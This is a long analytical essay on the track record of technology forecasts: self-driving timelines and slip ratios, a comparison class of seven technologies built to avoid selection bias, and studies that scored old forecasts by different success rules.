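The median ratio is at least about 2. Four of the fourteen forecasts are Musk's, and the median of the other ten is still at least 1.8. These are famous forecasts rather than a random sample, so the median probably overstates how late the industry's forecasts ran overall.

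Only five of the forecasts have come true, with ratios from 0.7 to 1.8. A small service or a single model was enough to fulfill each of them. Eight of the nine open forecasts required a large fleet, sale to the general public, driving on any road or service to half a country. The other was for a single coast-to-coast drive.

### Brin's five years and Zimmer's

Brin and Zimmer both gave five years. Brin's forecast came true after about eight years, 1.6 times as long as he predicted. Zimmer's still hasn't come true after more than ten years and isn't expected to soon.

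Brin said only that people would be able to experience the technology, without giving a place or a number of people. One company's service in one suburb of Phoenix, a city with dry weather and wide roads, was enough to fulfill that forecast. If Brin's listeners near San Francisco took the promise to be about their own roads, they waited until 2024, when Waymo opened its service there to everyone, and their ratio is above 2. At the same event, Brin also made a looser forecast that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade. If a taxi ride counts as commercially available, that forecast came true two years early.

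Zimmer's forecast required a driverless fleet to carry most passengers across all cities combined, so the fleet also had to be cheaper or better than Lyft's human drivers nearly everywhere. Lyft gave more than 800 million rides in 2024, so a majority would be over 400 million a year. At September's record rate, Waymo's rides in California come to about 19 million a year. In an undated slide deck, Lyft went further and forecast one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025.

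The lower bound on an open ratio can be misleading. Zimmer's forecast that car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025 has a lower bound of only 1.1, because its deadline passed less than a year ago. That looks better than Brin's 1.6, even though the event Brin forecast has happened and private car ownership in American cities is nowhere near ending.

### The companies that gave up

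Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Lyft sold its own unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in April 2021, five months before Zimmer's deadline. Ford and Volkswagen both stopped backing the startup Argo AI in 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM's self-driving company, Cruise, put driverless taxis on the streets of San Francisco, but in October 2023 one of them hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's license. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Apple never announced a date for its car, and cancelled the project in early 2024 after working on it for about ten years and reportedly spending more than $10 billion.

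Rinehart cites an estimate that companies had invested at least $160 billion in autonomous vehicles by late 2022. Investment on that scale did not ensure that companies met their forecast dates.

Ford's and GM's exits also affect the scoring. Their ratios rise every month, as if both companies were still working toward their forecasts. Counting both forecasts as never fulfilled raises the lower bound on the table's median from about 2 to 2.4.

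### Why the dates slipped

Rare situations are the usual explanation for the missed forecasts, and a good one. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver was watching television on a phone, but investigators also found that Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Years later two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because it sat at an odd angle behind its tow truck. Each such situation is rare, but there are a great many of them. The freeway ban shows that the list is still incomplete. Construction zones are not unusual, but Waymo's cars were driving into them after more than 270 million miles.

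A good demonstration is also easy to mistake for a nearly finished product. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert by itself. The best one managed about seven. A Stanford team's car finished the next year's course, and in 2007 several cars completed a 60-mile course among traffic. Anyone extrapolating from those results would have expected robotaxis by about 2010. But a car that completes 99 out of every 100 ten-mile trips without a mistake would give a superb demonstration and still go wrong about once every 1,000 miles. Human drivers, on the benchmark that Rinehart quotes, have a police-recorded crash about once every 214,000 miles. Not every mistake leads to a crash, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the car probably has to get many times better. Waymo says it gave the first fully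 driverless ride on public roads in 2015, and it needed five more years to sell such rides to the public. Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself was even less reliable as evidence, since a former engineer has testified that the company staged it.

Waymo's cars still rely on remote staff, who helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 200 miles or 1,760 times a day. Hubbard found that the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of help grows with the distance driven. The forecasts of the 2010s left out this workforce. Unless the rate falls, a bigger fleet will need more remote staff, and the saving on drivers will be smaller than it looks.

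Regulation probably explains less of the delay than rare driving situations do, though companies often blame it. Arizona legislated to attract self-driving companies, and 15 states passed 18 laws on autonomous vehicles in 2018 alone. Waymo still took until late 2020 to open in Phoenix, and no company met its forecast date in Texas either. In 2019 Musk separated the technology from its approval, expecting Tesla to finish the technology by mid-2020 and then persuade regulators, but the technology itself came late. Regulators have made more difference since the cars started working, by suspending Cruise, deciding which California counties Waymo may serve and closing freeways to the cars.

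Expanding city by city is slow and costly. Before opening somewhere new, Waymo runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads. Urmson told the SXSW audience that Google's engineers were still struggling with snow, and that places with good weather and easy roads might get the technology first, according to Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW*. Waymo's fleet is still concentrated in a few places. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only about 50 each in Houston and Orlando. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo drove in California earned nothing because no passenger was aboard, up from 41.1 percent.

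Expansion has sped up, though. Waymo served three metropolitan areas at the end of 2024 and at least 13 by September 2026. In October it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five of its markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

### How many miles would prove a car safe

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out, in *Driving to Safety*, how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They started from the US death rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or R = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a self-driving car were exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of covering n miles with no deaths would be (1 − R)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−Rn). To be 95 percent confident that the car is safer than R, this chance has to be no more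 than 5 percent:

e^(−Rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ R = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 test cars driving at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to cover this distance. By the middle of 2015, Google's test cars had driven a little over a million miles, less than half a percent of it. Six months later, Musk promised self-driving cars within two years. Neither his promise nor anyone else's could have been based on road testing over the full distance.

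Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026 and, at 3.90 million a week, passed 275 million in July. That distance would show that its cars are at least as safe as people only if nobody had died in a crash involving one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the US death rate includes every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million.

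The comparison has other problems. The formula assumes one unchanging driver, but Waymo has revised its software many times since 2020, so early miles are weak evidence about the current version. The national rate also covers rural highways, where crashes are deadlier than on the city streets that Waymo mostly drives.

Injuries are a better measure than deaths because they are far more common. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths at the national rate, but in about 760 crashes with a reported injury on the benchmark that Rinehart quotes. That benchmark comes from a study that Waymo carried out with insurance researchers, which found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 percent. Waymo has an interest in the result, which dates from 2023, but a gap that large is hard to attribute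 to the choice of benchmark.

The need for this kind of proof doesn't explain why the first service was late. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 with a tiny fraction of 275 million driverless miles, relying instead on testing, simulation and other evidence. The need for proof does help explain why a careful company would grow slowly afterwards, because it would take a large fleet to collect enough miles to justify running one.

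### Were the forecasts right, only early?

People who made or believed these forecasts can point out that the cars did come, and several of the pessimists were wrong too. Business Insider had forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, but in 2020 it ran a story suggesting that total autonomy could be decades away. That story may yet be right about Level 5, but anyone who took it to be about robotaxis would have been wrong within the year. Rinehart, who admits to having always been pessimistic about the technology, was writing by 2024 that its promise was "very real".

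The defence holds for Brin's forecast, Baidu's forecast of public rides and Urmson's later forecasts, which all concerned a first service or a small one. Anyone who dismissed Brin's 2012 forecast as hype at the time would have been more wrong than Brin was.

Describing a missed forecast as early works less well for Ford and GM. Each company forecast what it would do itself and then gave up, so Waymo's success doesn't make their forecasts early. This matters to anyone who acted on those forecasts, because people invest in particular companies, not in self-driving in general.

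The test for Zimmer's forecast is whether anyone can say when it will come true. In the title of the breakdown, Herger asks whether Waymo gives four million rides a month, which would be 48 million a year. Suppose that it does, that its rides grow by 50 percent a year, as they did in California between September 2025 and September 2026, and that every one of them counts as a Lyft ride. They would then pass 400 million a year in about 2032, which gives a ratio of about 3. All three assumptions are generous, the last unreasonably so. If the forecast takes about three times as long as promised even on these assumptions, it is not useful to call it right but early.

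Musk's forecasts are harder to judge. Tesla had cars driving without supervision in Austin by 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) described this as slow going. If that counted as fulfilling the 2015 forecast, the ratio would be about 5. But Musk was talking about any road in any condition in 2015, while Urmson described a robotaxi that keeps to parts of a few cities in 2016.

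Urmson's son would have turned 16 in about 2019, a year before Waymo opened in Phoenix and about five years before it opened to everyone in San Francisco, so a family relying on the forecast would still have had to teach him to drive.

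## Choosing comparable technologies without picking only the failures

The median slip ratio of about 2 for the self-driving forecasts comes from a single technology. Someone with a forecast about AI in medicine or law needs a broader reference class. The easiest way to build one, listing famous predictions that went wrong, determines the result in advance because it includes only failures.

### Lists of failed predictions

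A list of famous wrong predictions published by the news site Quartz includes a scholar's case against heavier-than-air flight, which appeared in an academic journal about two months before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. It also includes the remark credited to IBM's chairman Thomas Watson that the world might want "maybe five computers", though Quartz notes that the wording is disputed. Anyone who relies on this list will conclude that doubters are usually wrong, while a list of unfulfilled predictions, such as flying cars and moon colonies, would leave the opposite impression.

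Neither list can supply a base rate, because its compilers chose the entries by how they turned out, which is selection bias. A list of twenty predictions that failed badly would look the same whether twenty or nine hundred out of a thousand had failed.

### Writing the rule first

Researchers can avoid picking only the failures by setting a rule for what to include in the comparison class before they look up the outcomes. A workable rule for industry timelines might include every forecast from a government body or leading company that gave a number and a date at least four years away, provided that date has passed. The rule should also specify where to search, because otherwise researchers will choose from the cases they happen to remember.

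Even one old magazine article can serve as a small search for past forecasts. *Mobile phones* (Leinster, 1984), published in Fortune that August, described the new American car telephone business. It projected nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even in the unlikely case that prices didn't fall. *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry* (Anderson, 1995) put the actual number at 5.3 million, but the miss is more forgivable than it looks because the projection was a floor. Leinster also cited estimates that calls would bring in $4 billion a year by 1994. Sheth and Sisodia, writing in the mid-1990s, counted about 20 million subscribers paying around $70 a month, or about $17 billion a year.

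The same article also has a forecast that was too optimistic. The co-founder of Mobile Satellite hoped to connect rural phones by satellite in 1988, but no American satellite for that purpose flew until 1995, about two and a half times as long as forecast. Including every dated forecast in the article prevents a searcher from choosing only the subscriber forecast to show timidity or only the satellite forecast to show hype.

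The rule also has to define what counts as a forecast. In three of the seven cases below, the source could later say it had never made one, because the US Congress passed a legal requirement, the chief executive of Ericsson offered a "vision", and the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios. A reasonable test is whether a responsible body published a number for a date and other people planned around it, which admits all three. Leaving out the IEA's scenarios but including Ericsson's vision would bias the class towards forecasts that were too early.

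Finally, each entry should name the forecaster, because a technology's backers and its doubters often publish very different numbers in the same year.

The seven cases are well known, so people have already selected them for their outcomes. They are useful for testing which features go with early or late forecasts and for showing how much selection matters, but four in seven is not a base rate for new technologies.

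### Four forecasts that were too high

#### Nuclear power

The famous forecast for American nuclear power comes from *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972), published by the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry. *Nuclear power 1973-2000* projected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000, with a gigawatt being roughly the output of one large reactor. The actual figure was about 98 gigawatts. Even the low forecast was slightly more than the total capacity of all US power stations in 2000.

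The commission had reasons for optimism. Resources, a magazine on energy and the environment, reported in 1967 that electric utilities had planned 30 new nuclear plants in nine and a half months, and that the commission kept raising its long-range projection. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. But at about one gigawatt each, 23 reactors a year for 27 years comes to about 620 gigawatts, so even the low forecast required orders to rise above a record pace and stay there for a generation. Instead, the oil shocks slowed growth in electricity demand, and utilities cancelled reactors they had already ordered.

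Official expectations came down slowly. The GAO (1979), Congress's auditor, examined a scenario in which US nuclear capacity reached 340 gigawatts by 2000. The scenario assumed that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island would not affect long-term growth. In another scenario, the government issued no more construction permits and utilities only finished the plants that already had them. Even then, capacity peaked at 152 gigawatts, about 50% more than the country got.

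Whether the Atomic Energy Commission looks too optimistic depends on which of its forecasts is used. In 1962 it projected 5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40 by 1980, and the actual figures were higher, at about 7 and 52. Its well-known overestimate came ten years later. A rule for choosing cases therefore has to specify which forecast to use when a source has made several, such as the last one before a fixed date.

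#### Supersonic airliners

People in the 1960s called the supersonic airliner "inevitable". *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) attributes the US government's commitment to a general conviction among the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force that it was the next inevitable advance. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) also describes a feeling that it was the next step in progress. President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, and planners expected the aircraft to fly at three times the speed of sound, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

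Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which, as Primack and von Hippel point out, had itself concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme. Few people doubted that engineers could build the aircraft, but even the manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that it would compete with large ordinary jets. The mistake in the forecast was therefore to treat the ability to build the aircraft as evidence that it would be adopted.

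People usually cite an official forecast, credited to the Federal Aviation Administration, of about 500 American supersonic airliners sold by 1990. Most readers find this number in later histories, not in a document from the 1960s, so it deserves less trust than the Atomic Energy Commission's. Even if the number is misreported, the forecast was too high, because none were sold. The programme's director could cite 24 congressional committees that had studied and endorsed it, but both houses of Congress voted against further funding in March 1971. The historian Horwitch suggests that this was perhaps the first time national prestige and foreign rivalry failed to save such a government project. Britain and France did build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service.

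#### Cellulosic ethanol

Cellulosic ethanol is motor fuel made from stalks, grass and wood instead of grain. In 2007 Congress required fuel companies to use rising amounts of it and similar fuels, from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 3 billion in 2015 and 16 billion in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* gives these volumes. Even a legal requirement didn't guarantee supply. Companies couldn't blend a fuel that hardly anyone was making, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the requirement every year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), it fell from 100 million gallons to 6.5 million for 2010, and from 1 billion to 810,185 for 2013.

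The EPA's short-term projections were also far too high. For 2013 it first proposed 14 million gallons, about 17 times the amount it finally required. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, objected that this figure came partly from meetings with the producers' executives, whose statements had been unreliable for three years. The group had an interest in the argument because it opposed the mandate, but it was right to doubt the figure.

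Volumes of cellulosic biofuel rose later, partly because the EPA widened the definition to include gas from landfills and other biogas, which isn't ethanol (Advanced Biofuels USA, *EPA Moves Goalposts with New Definition for Cellulosic Biofuels*). Even so, the refiners' trade association AFPM (2023) estimated 2023 production at roughly 700 million to 760 million gallons, less than 5 percent of what the 2007 law had set for 2022. The refiners gained from a low estimate because they were petitioning for relief from the mandate, but the EPA (2025) later waived part of the 2024 requirement because of another shortfall.

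#### Fifty billion connected devices

In 2010 Hans Vestberg, chief executive of the Swedish network company Ericsson, told shareholders that there would be 50 billion internet-connected devices by 2020. CircleID quotes the reasoning as "everything that will benefit from being connected will be connected", which treats adoption as inevitable and makes no allowance for what a connection costs or whether the owner wants it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* traces the number to Vestberg's presentation and to a 2011 paper by Dave Evans for the network equipment maker Cisco.

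In that paper, Cisco forecast 25 billion devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020. It said these numbers did not account for rapid advances in technology, so they would have seemed cautious to a reader. Yet Cisco later put the 2015 total at 16.3 billion and cut its 2020 forecast to 26.3 billion. Eseye, a company that sells device connections, put the actual 2020 figure nearer nine billion, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Why was the IoT vision so drastically wrong?* (2020).

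The gap between nine and 26 billion probably comes from different definitions. Hunn, in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, notes that the original 50 billion covered everything from phones to smart televisions to tractors. The forecast was about double the actual number on that broad definition, and more than five times Eseye's count.

### Three forecasts that were too low

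#### Solar power

The IEA, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, projected in its 2009 World Energy Outlook that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016, in about a third of the time.

The agency repeatedly made similar mistakes. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's projections with actual solar installations. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the new data, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly flat. Carbon Brief (2016) found the same pattern in the agency's five-year forecasts for all renewables, which showed growth slowing although it had increased every year for a decade. In 2021 the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar by another 25 percent, according to Carbon Brief's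 *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

One defence is that a scenario shows what would follow from given policies, and governments kept adopting stronger ones. This accounts for some of the error, but an agency that has watched policies strengthen for ten years can expect them to strengthen again. A journal study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarised, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar and wind were far too low.

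#### Mobile phones

The story usually goes that the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, and that AT&T therefore left the business. Accounts differ on the details. *Toward Mobility*, published by WatersTechnology, dates the forecast to 1980 and applies it to the United States. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, applies it to the whole world. Sheth and Sisodia, whose account is much older than either, credit AT&T's own Bell Labs and don't mention McKinsey. Nobody seems to have produced the original document behind the 900,000 figure.

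Better-documented forecasts of cellular adoption were also too low. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of the phone company Telephone and Data Systems, predicted just over 2 million American subscribers by the end of the century, which seemed boastful at the time. RCR Wireless' *Robust carrier growth, consolidation has kept marketers busy* (2008) quotes this forecast and gives the actual figure for 2000 as 97 million. The White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* puts it above 100 million. The industry passed its first million less than four years after its launch in October 1983, according to a 1999 review in RCR Wireless. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Cords, No Wires, No Limits* (1990), an AT&T executive admitted that the company had been "dead wrong" to expect that cellular would never be a big deal.

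A forecast that is too low can cost a company as much as one that is too high. AT&T gave up its cellular holdings when the government broke up the company in 1984, and a decade later it paid about $12 billion for McCaw Cellular to get back into the business.

#### DNA sequencing

The usual example here is a chart from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracked costs at the laboratories it funded. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $1,200 in late 2015. The chart compares the cost with Moore's law, the tendency of computer chips to double in capacity about every two years. If the cost had halved every two years, it would still have been about $720,000 in late 2015.

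But nobody had forecast that sequencing costs would follow Moore's law, so the chart doesn't show a failed forecast. The dated forecasts were much more accurate. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence one human genome in 15 years for $3 billion, and its scientists finished in 2003 for about $2.7 billion. In 2004 the institute set a goal of a $1,000 genome within ten years, which it nearly met. Sequencing is therefore the weakest of the three cases, but it belongs with them because the project beat its schedule, though only by about two years.

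The table uses the same conventions as the self-driving scores.

| Technology | Forecaster | Number forecast | Number reached | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000 | About 98 | Open, at least 1.9 |
| US supersonic airliner | Federal Aviation Administration, about 1967 | About 500 sold by 1990 | None | Open, at least 2.5 |
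| US cellulosic fuel | Congress, 2007 | 16 billion gallons in 2022 | At most 0.76 billion in 2023 | Open, at least 1.3 |
| Connected devices | Ericsson, 2010 | 50 billion by 2020 | 9 to 26 billion, by definition used | Open, at least 1.6 |
| Solar power | IEA, 2009 | 244 gigawatts by 2030 | Passed in 2016 | About 0.3 |
| US mobile phones | Unknown, for AT&T, about 1980 | 900,000 by 2000 | Passed in 1987 | About 0.3 |
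| DNA sequencing | Human Genome Project, 1990 | One genome by 2005 | Finished in 2003 | About 0.8 |

### What separates the two groups

In six of the seven cases, size separates the forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. Forecasts were too high for reactors, airliners and fuel refineries, which are large projects that companies build a few at a time. They were too low for solar panels, phones and DNA samples, which are small units that companies make or process in huge numbers. A plausible reason is that a panel maker can see the result of a change within weeks, while a reactor builder may wait ten years to learn whether a design was good. The seventh case, connected devices, is the exception, because they are also small and numerous but their forecast was too high.

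Checking whether costs had been falling also sorts six of the seven technologies correctly, provided that the record existed when the forecaster wrote. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades by 2009. In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 to buy and install, and Leinster quotes the head of the electronics retailer Tandy as thinking that the price could halve within two years. By the mid-1990s the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100. Reactor costs rose, and the manufacturers that had sold reactors at fixed prices in the 1960s bore heavy unexpected costs. Connected devices are again the exception. Their chips and sensors were getting cheaper too, but a lower price brings in buyers only if they want the product, and Ericsson and Cisco had counted the things that could be connected without asking how many owners would want to connect them.

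Whether the work is physical or informational is a weaker guide. Mobile phones and connected devices both carry information, but phones beat their forecast while connected devices missed theirs. Solar panels are entirely physical and beat their forecast by a wide margin.

Permits and infrastructure are an even weaker explanation, although people often cite them. They fit nuclear power and the supersonic airliner, which would have needed permission to make sonic booms over land. But cellulosic ethanol failed even though Congress required companies to buy it. Mobile phones needed scarce radio frequencies, government licences and a network of antennas, and still grew far faster than forecast.

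The history of the mobile phone suggests that a technology's need for permits helps predict when it will be deployed, but is of very little help in predicting adoption afterwards. Engel, who was an engineer at Bell Labs, recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that Bell Labs submitted a full system design to the US communications regulator in December 1971. Broadcasters and radio manufacturers fought over the frequencies, and then rival companies fought over the licences. By Engel's reckoning, commercial service in the United States came about thirteen years late, while Japan and the Scandinavian countries quickly put the published design to use. A 1971 forecast that Americans would soon have mobile phones would have been much too early, but forecasts of demand made once the licences came through were much too low.

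With so few cases, a feature can fit by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature, the feature would sort at least six of the seven correctly about 6 percent of the time (8 ÷ 128). With four such features, the chance that at least one does that well is about 23 percent. People also proposed these features after they knew the outcomes, which makes a good fit more likely. Size and falling costs deserve some weight, mostly because a mechanism links them to the outcomes.

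The forecaster's position matters too. The people who made the four high forecasts sold the technology, sponsored it or had a duty to promote it. But Porter, who worked for a company in the mobile phone business, made a forecast that was far too low, and the Human Genome Project finished before the date its planners had set.

An AI announcement can fall into both groups. A language model is sold in very small units at falling prices, like phone calls, while the data centre behind it is a large project that needs land, power and permits. Robotaxis are also mixed. It makes sense to split such a forecast and compare each part with its own group.

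### What happens when the successes drop out

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often forecasts like these are too early. Four of the seven in the table were, or 57 percent. A colleague then removes solar power, mobile phones and DNA sequencing because the subject is hype and these technologies lived up to theirs. All four remaining forecasts were too early, so the rate rises to 100 percent. The colleague changed no figure in the table, but used the outcomes to choose which rows to keep.

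The choice of cases also changes the median slip ratio. Across all seven cases it is at least 1.3, which turns a new ten-year forecast into at least 13 years. Across the four failures alone it is at least about 1.75, which turns the same forecast into at least 17.5 years.

Neither percentage is precise. If the seven were a random sample, which they aren't, the 95 percent confidence interval for four in seven would run from about 18 to 90 percent. For four in four, it would run from about 40 to 100 percent, so even the colleague's hand-picked cases would not show that nearly every forecast is too early.

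The colleague could argue more convincingly that neither forecast shows how far to trust a company promoting its own product, because the IEA doesn't sell solar panels and whoever advised AT&T was a doubter. Restricting the class to forecasters with a stake in the technology is legitimate, because the restriction depends on who made the forecast, not whether it came true. But the rule has to apply to every forecast. It removes solar power but keeps DNA sequencing, since the planners of the Human Genome Project were its promoters. It also keeps mobile phones, with Porter's forecast replacing the untraceable one. Of the six remaining forecasts, four (67 percent) were too early.

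## How accurate technology forecasts have been when researchers scored them

Seven well-known cases cannot supply a base rate, but several research teams have scored every forecast they could check in whole sets of old ones. One team found that 14 percent of technology forecasts made more than ten years ahead succeeded, while another scored forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead as 76 percent accurate on average. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as a success.

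### Did the technology exist by the deadline?

In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts from industry and universities rated how each one had turned out, on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?"). According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 met that standard. The highest-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

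Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He reads it this way partly because they also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations and were willing to put the chances of some of those as high as 83 percent.

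Albright also grouped the forecasts by field. About 80 percent were right in computers and communication, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. His explanation is that computing and communication were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow, and that falling costs then drew more people into the work, which kept the trend going. Whether a technology had a record of falling costs also correctly separated six of the seven technologies in the previous comparison. But the 100 forecasts cover nine fields, so the 80 percent may be based on only a dozen or so of them.

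A separate set of forecasts has a similar gap. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had the system on sale or in use, even experimentally, or had a prototype that had passed its qualification tests. They could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true".

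The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. If the two kinds were equally easy to forecast, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, or 3.5 percent if half-true forecasts count as wrong. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious.

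The 0.76 score probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Nobody measured how obvious each statement would have seemed in the 1990s, and both authors held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-term military forecasts are worth making. The set also includes predictions that a technology would not arrive, so the score doesn't mean that three-quarters of the promised technologies did. For example, one source predicted that no ground or air vehicle would carry laser weapons, while others predicted an aircraft laser that could destroy another aircraft.

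### Did it arrive near the forecast date?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted year, which means a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. Longer forecasts did worse even though the allowance grows with the period, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to six for a twenty-year one.

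Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), done for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, covered technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. About a third succeeded at every time range: 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20, and 36 percent beyond 20. Among technology forecasts alone, 47 of 128 succeeded (37 percent).

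The same firm, using the same rule, found 14 percent of long-range technology forecasts accurate in its first study and 37 percent in its second, so the difference probably comes from the forecasts themselves. For the second study, the foundation had picked documents whose authors seemed to have put in serious effort and to know how hard long-range forecasting is. Careful forecasters may also decline to forecast what they have little basis to predict. Open Philanthropy later scored 743 predictions about its own grants and found no clear relationship between accuracy and how far ahead they looked, but it noted that this holds only for the forecasts its staff choose to make.

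### One forecast, scored by each rule

Suppose a company says today that its bridge-inspection robot will be on sale in ten years. A prototype passes its qualification tests in year 9, and the robot goes on sale in year 14.

| Rule | What counts as success | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues; Mullins | On sale between year 7 and year 13 | Miss, by one year |
| Albright | Average rating of 2 or lower at the deadline | Probably a miss, since "Not Yet" scores 3 |
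| Kott and Perconti | Qualified prototype, sale or trial use by year 10 | Entirely true, 1 out of 1 |
| Slip ratio | No pass mark | 1.4 |

If every forecast in a set turned out like this one, Fye's team would report a success rate of 0 percent, and Kott and Perconti would report an accuracy of 100 percent. Both figures would be correct, because Kott and Perconti score capability, while the 30 percent rule is applied here to deployment and its date. The scores would also differ for early arrivals, so a robot that went on sale in year 5 would be a miss under the 30 percent rule but a full success for Kott and Perconti.

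If the prototype too had come in year 14, Kott and Perconti's judges would give the company 0, or partial credit if an earlier machine did some of the job. Kott and Perconti also counted the statements that had pointed to a promising and still active line of research, whether or not the system existed. By that test, 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 percent, were correct, and the company's forecast of the late robot would pass too.

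Partial credit alone can change a forecaster's accuracy rate considerably. The annual State of AI Report grades its own forecasts and counts 53 percent of 59 as hits, or 66 percent with partial credit.

The rules explain only part of the gap between 14 and 76 percent. In Mullins's set, with a few outliers removed, 36 percent of the events happened near the forecast date and 56 percent had happened at some point. Dropping the date requirement added 20 points, but the rate was still well short of 76 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the forecasts, the partial credit and the judges.

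### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. This is surprising given that the self-driving forecasts had a median slip ratio of at least 2.

Part of the explanation is that the average leaves out events that hadn't happened. Mullins had timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, and some of the other 187 may be very late. Leaving out such events would also cut the self-driving median to about 1.1.

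Two other choices make the forecasts look somewhat less late than they were. Mullins excluded twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. Across the remaining 236, events came about a year earlier than forecast on average. If all twelve excluded events were late, as Mullins's description suggests, including them would make the average at least slightly late. According to the notes to Open Philanthropy's review of the study, many forecasts with no arrival date also received an error of zero, such as the forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. These entries pull the typical error towards zero.

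The finding that forecasts don't lean early or late therefore applies to events that happened, and mostly to forecasters with nothing to sell. Governments and international bodies produced ten of Mullins's sixteen documents. The finding doesn't show that companies are as likely to be late as early when they forecast their own products.

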